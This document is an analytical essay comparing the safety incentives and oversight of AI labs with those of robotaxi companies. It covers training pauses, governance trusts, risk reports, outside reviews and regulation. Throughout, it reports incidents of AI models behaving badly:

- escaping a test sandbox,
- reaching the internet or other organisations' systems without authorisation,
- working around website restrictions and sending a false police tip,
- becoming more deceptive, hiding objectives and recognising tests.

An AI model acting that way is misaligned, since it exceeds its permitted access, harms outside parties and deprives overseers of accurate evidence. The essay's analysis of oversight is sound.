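In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including the largest run it had planned, and moved resources to safety.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused its most capable models, this time stopping both training and evaluation, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety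 systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was also more deceptive.

These decisions are good evidence that a company losing money will not always press ahead. OpenAI was burning about $1.4 billion every 11 days, the length of the second pause, and was about to ask investors for more money, which gave it a strong reason to show them a new model. It still refused to release a model it could have sold, though no regulator had ordered it to stop.

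The pauses were short, however, and both came only after incidents, as Uber's did in 2018. OpenAI was also under political pressure, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay. It lost only a few weeks of sales to the delay, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its shortage of computing capacity may have further reduced the revenue it lost from the pauses, although nobody has shown that this influenced the decision.

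Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted rival labs to pause too. That would have removed much of the commercial cost, because a lab loses fewer customers during a pause if its competitors also pause. OpenAI promised that September to support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress. A lab can sincerely believe that its rivals should slow down too and also benefit if they do, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart until the lab has to slow down while its rivals do not.

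Anthropic gave up business to keep limits on how customers may use its models, which are different from thresholds for how safe the models must be. In February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the president told federal agencies to stop using its models because it would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Department of War also designated the company a national security risk, and that the two were still in court over this in the autumn. The dispute makes it harder to argue that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it would give up any principle for revenue.

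### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at both labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the companies had found these models, far more powerful than the public ones, hard to contain or control. Some of the people Axios described thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

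OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Neither reply disputes that there is a problem. The report does not show how many employees share these doubts or whether managers have overruled them, so it is weaker evidence of a loosened threshold than the cut in testing time. It does show a conflict between safety and the labs' finances that will become more expensive if it continues. A model that a lab never releases earns nothing directly from customers, but the lab has already paid to train it. The model can still write code and do research for the lab, so managers have a commercial reason to use it internally even if they judge it too dangerous to sell. A threshold that applies only to public releases would not prevent that use.

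### Who can say no to investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. Each also has a body meant to protect that purpose.

At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. On most other matters, a single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes.

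Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders or replace most of the directors. GM, by contrast, owned most of Cruise and could close it. The law still allows the founders and directors to listen to shareholders, and the founders are large shareholders themselves.

Critics have long doubted whether the Trust could resist a determined group of owners. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust. He considered this an advantage, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can now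 overrule the Trust. On that reading, outside investors have less control, but founders and employees also gain when the shares rise.

Anthropic designed the Trust to have a limited role. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but that the Trust could, for example, make sure managers tested future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that the model adds little to the risk other labs already create, the Trust and the board must both approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside review of these reports. Fried noted that the arrangement had not yet faced a real test. If one came, the Trust might be able to block a release, but Anthropic would still owe the $70 billion due that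 year.

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of the company's public purpose. Anthropic still sold the shares above the expected range, so any discount did not prevent a record sale.

In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and the board reversed its decision. The directors most concerned with safety then lost their seats. Fried concluded that their attempt to make OpenAI safer had made it less safe. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but had no way to keep the company's staff and funding if it did.

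Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions related to safety, which is formally a stronger power than the Trust has. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would use the veto are also responsible for OpenAI's finances. Fried predicted in June 2026 that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, the company might ask the state attorneys general who oversee it to change the terms. By December OpenAI was struggling to raise money, although investors were more worried about its losses than its structure.

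### What Anthropic warned its investors about

Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models behaved badly in ways their developers did not notice, they could undermine the work meant to control them. Anthropic also says its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how safe they are. A lab in that position could keep the same written threshold while relying on weaker evidence each year.

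These warnings may protect managers who want to be careful, because investors who read them before buying shares would find it harder to complain that Anthropic had misled them if it later delayed a model for safety. The warnings also protect the company if it does not delay and something goes wrong, so readers can infer little from them about what it will do. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that the company would lose to its rivals unless its models learned to improve AI themselves, the ability for which Anthropic had raised its safety threshold in February.

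Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. This is Shavell's problem on a much larger scale, because such a catastrophe could cost many times the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic is worth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The owners would be among the victims, so they have a reason to take care even if their liability is limited. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, closely matched teams give up their precautions even though they share the danger.

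## Which robotaxi lessons apply to AI labs

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on self-driving cars, compared them with language models in her July 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that both technologies make statistical guesses, so their failures are hard to predict, and that removing the human driver replaces driving errors with coding errors. Her comparison was mainly about the technology, but the histories of Uber, Cruise and Waymo also show how companies measure risk, report accidents and decide whether to stop when each of these is expensive. Some of those lessons apply to AI labs much better than others.

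### Companies that measure themselves

California let each robotaxi company decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, so two companies with identical cars could report very different disengagement rates. An AI lab has even more control over its measurements. It designs many of the tests of its own models, runs them, decides which results to publish, and sets the thresholds it compares the results with.

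Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

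*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety threshold is also a doubling. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

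The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a value above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

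The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so Anthropic could have defended either description. Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents when their financial results were close to target, and a lab just below a safety threshold may face a similar temptation. But Anthropic had little to gain by staying below this threshold, since crossing it mainly committed the company to goals on its own safety roadmap. It was also preparing to sell shares, and some investors would have welcomed faster progress. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. No public evidence connects the August wording to money.

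METR also published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The table gives the main results, as reported by Brinsa and by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| What METR looked at | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
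|---|---|
| All the evidence, public and private | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| A similar index with every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| Staff polls on how much faster AI made their own work | About 12 times |

The last row measures something different from the others, and Cotra explains how 12 and 2 could both be right. Researchers' labour is only one input to progress. If computing power for experiments matters about as much as labour, finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speed-up), and more once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Cruise's low disengagement rate and its frequent remote assistance could likewise both be accurate. In either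 case, a company could give a very different impression by reporting only one of the two figures.

The comparison with disengagement reports is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because those reports never gave California's DMV eleven weeks with a robotaxi company's internal data. But no agency requires AI labs to publish even one flawed measure in a common format, so in that respect their problem is worse.

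An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have hidden abilities. The prospect of its miles appearing in a state report did not make a Cruise car drive more carefully, although it may have made the safety driver hesitate to take over. Better-designed tests would help with both problems, but a lab has to consider whether the model itself is distorting the results.

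Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that models scored so highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. A robotaxi company that ran out of informative tests could still measure safety by counting crashes.

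### What the outside reviewers could publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose when a removal mattered. METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists some of what readers cannot see, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

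Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were also commercially sensitive.

This is a better reason for secrecy than robotaxi companies usually have. Publishing how Anthropic speeds up research may help rivals build dangerous models sooner, whereas publishing how a company's robotaxis crash may help rivals avoid the same crashes. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have been dangerous to publish. Tesla also kept its crash descriptions from the public, but NHTSA could read them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions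 as a condition of getting a report at all and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would allow a public authority to check the evidence without giving it to other labs.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was directly relevant to safety culture because it could have shown whether Anthropic's safety researchers struggle to get enough computing power, as Jan Leike said his team did at OpenAI.

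METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It was therefore more financially independent than Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired. But the law firm could quote embarrassing internal messages at length. Cruise published the firm's report after losing its permits, when it needed to regain regulators' trust. Anthropic faced no such pressure, so it could protect more information.

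METR also depends on labs for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, and disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a separate review that October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Regulators can't rely on a company with a veto to let critical reviews through, even though it may do so for years.

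### Incidents that only the lab can see

Anthropic disclosed its models' misbehaviour, whereas Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases where Claude worked around restrictions or took actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

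On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model was taking part in an automated exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

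Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within hours and decided not to volunteer it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic seems to have taken a long time to notice the incident, and no public evidence suggests that it knew for months and kept quiet. The police were uninformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. Penalties for false reports might have changed Cruise's behaviour, whereas a lab that has not noticed an incident needs better monitoring.

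Anthropic has missed other problems. In its August risk report, it disclosed that one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap for eleven months. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Without that review, the company might not have noticed its mistake. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

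Robotaxi companies also miss things, but people usually witness their mistakes. A police officer can see a Waymo car pass a school bus, and firefighters were at the scene of Cruise's crash. For many lab incidents, the best record is a transcript on the lab's own computers. The more carefully a lab searches those transcripts, the more incidents it will find, and the worse it will look compared with a lab that hasn't searched. Comparing labs' incident counts therefore requires knowing how much each lab checked, just as comparing robotaxi crashes requires knowing how many miles each company drove.

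Anthropic published the October cases the month before its IPO, when bad publicity could have been expensive. This is some evidence that financial pressure did not prevent disclosure, although securities law also penalises companies that hide important risks from investors. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He approved on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

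Rivals can make disclosure easier too. OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. In response, Anthropic began its own search and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, where it encouraged other labs to do the same. Once one lab has admitted a problem, a second loses less by admitting a similar one, and customers may wonder about labs that stay silent.

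Waymo twice believed it had fixed a fault that then recurred, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the company's school-bus recall had worked. AI labs' fixes get less outside checking of this kind. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

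### Who can order a halt

Robotaxi companies need permits, so California's DMV could suspend Cruise's driverless service in the state with immediate effect. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let the rest of the service continue. Neither California nor the European Union requires a permit to train or release an AI model. Their main laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the EU's AI Act.

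| | Robotaxis in California | AI labs under SB 53 | AI labs under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | State permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | None | None |
| Incidents to report | Crashes, stranded cars and some malfunctions | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | Five days for serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
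| Power to stop | The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit | None | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Largest fine | About $139 million for related failures in federal crash reporting | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, a protection that might have helped someone like the anonymous writer who warned regulators about Cruise. But the largest fine is about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes, and the law gives the state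 no power to halt a model.

The framework requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pre-revenue lab with billions from investors could therefore train an equally powerful model without having to publish a framework, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents. Uber and Cruise had their worst crashes while they were earning almost nothing from self-driving cars. California requires driverless permits regardless of a company's revenue, and lawmakers could do the same with AI safety frameworks.

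SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The false police tip would probably not qualify. By contrast, California's robotaxi rules now require reports of stranded cars and hard braking, so officials have a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

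The EU has stronger powers. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. But its powers mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it may have difficulty applying them to a model that an American lab uses only internally.

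American federal policy has moved in different directions. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Ten months later, Anthropic's report about government websites led the White House to impose a reporting mandate, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) described a directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The government can also punish a lab by refusing to buy from it, though this does not stop the lab from training its next model. It refused to buy from Anthropic in their dispute over limits on how customers may use its models.

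Copying the DMV's power exactly would have drawbacks. A suspension that stopped all of Anthropic's sales would cost it about $185 million a day and interrupt many businesses that rely on its models, so officials might hesitate to use it. The threat would also give the company a strong reason to hide an incident, as Cruise may have done. The freeway ban is a better precedent, because officials could similarly restrict one ability, one kind of customer or one training run while the rest of the business continued. Such a restriction works only if the lab still controls the model, because nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

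### Harms too rare to count

Waymo can compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers because injuries are common enough to count over a few million miles. AI labs can't make this kind of comparison for the disasters that worry Anthropic most, because those have never happened. By the method RAND used for road deaths, a regulator would need about 300 years of lab operation without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that a lab's chance of causing one was below 1% a year. Five labs operating at once would need 60 years, and their models would have changed completely long before then.

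Labs therefore have to rely on indirect evidence even more than Cruise did when it removed its safety drivers. Lesser incidents can provide some of that evidence. The DMV reasonably treated Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 as a warning, even though none of them hurt anyone. A lab can count the times its models reach systems they were told not to touch. All four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests came from environments built by the same outside partner and wrongly connected to the internet, so engineers could remove the common cause, as they could with a fault in Waymo's software.

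It is less clear how well small incidents predict disasters in AI than in self-driving cars. A car that drives between cones at freeway speed could obviously kill a worker. But nobody knows how often a model that works around a website's restrictions would also help cause a catastrophe, or whether a more capable model would fail in the same way. If fewer incidents were recorded, training might have worked, or models might have become better at avoiding detection.

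Harm from AI may also be harder to contain. A robotaxi crash happens in one place, and the company can park the fleet while it investigates. Damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease could spread across borders even after the lab turned off the model. The argument for launching imperfect cars early is that engineers learn from experience. That argument is weaker for AI when a single failure could be irreversible, but it still applies to ordinary chatbot errors that a lab can correct the same week.

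### Harm before release

In 2026 Anthropic published incidents that it had found during tests and internal use, so a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have prevented them. A lab's staff may use a model for months before customers get it. Brinsa notes that METR found it useful to know when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, because some of the most capable models never reach the public.

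The difference from robotaxis is smaller than it looks, because California requires permits for testing as well as for paid service. A similar scheme for AI would require approval before a lab first lets a model act on the internet or gives it to staff as a research agent. OpenAI has begun reviewing research models internally before releasing them to staff, which follows this pattern except that OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes.

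Testing permits are easier to enforce for cars than for AI models because anyone can see a test car on the street. An inspector would need access to a lab's computers to know which model it was running, and would have to protect trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Labs would also often want to hire the regulator's staff who understood the systems well enough to judge them.

### Losses larger than the company

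General Motors lost far more from Cruise's crash than the injured pedestrian received in compensation, so the risk to its business gave the company a strong reason to be careful. For an AI lab, that reason may be too weak. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the harm from a disaster that killed about 108,000 people would equal Anthropic's entire market value of $1.4 trillion, and any further deaths would not increase what the company could lose. For Waymo, valued at $126 billion, the equivalent is about 9,700 deaths, many more than a robotaxi fleet of a few thousand cars is ever likely to cause.

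Below that limit, the lesson from Cruise still applies. Under SB 53, a single incident is a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could pay for many disasters of that size, and it could lose its customers' trust after a much smaller one. The threat of financial loss gives a lab reason to prevent the accidents that most resemble robotaxi crashes, but that incentive weakens as the possible harm grows.
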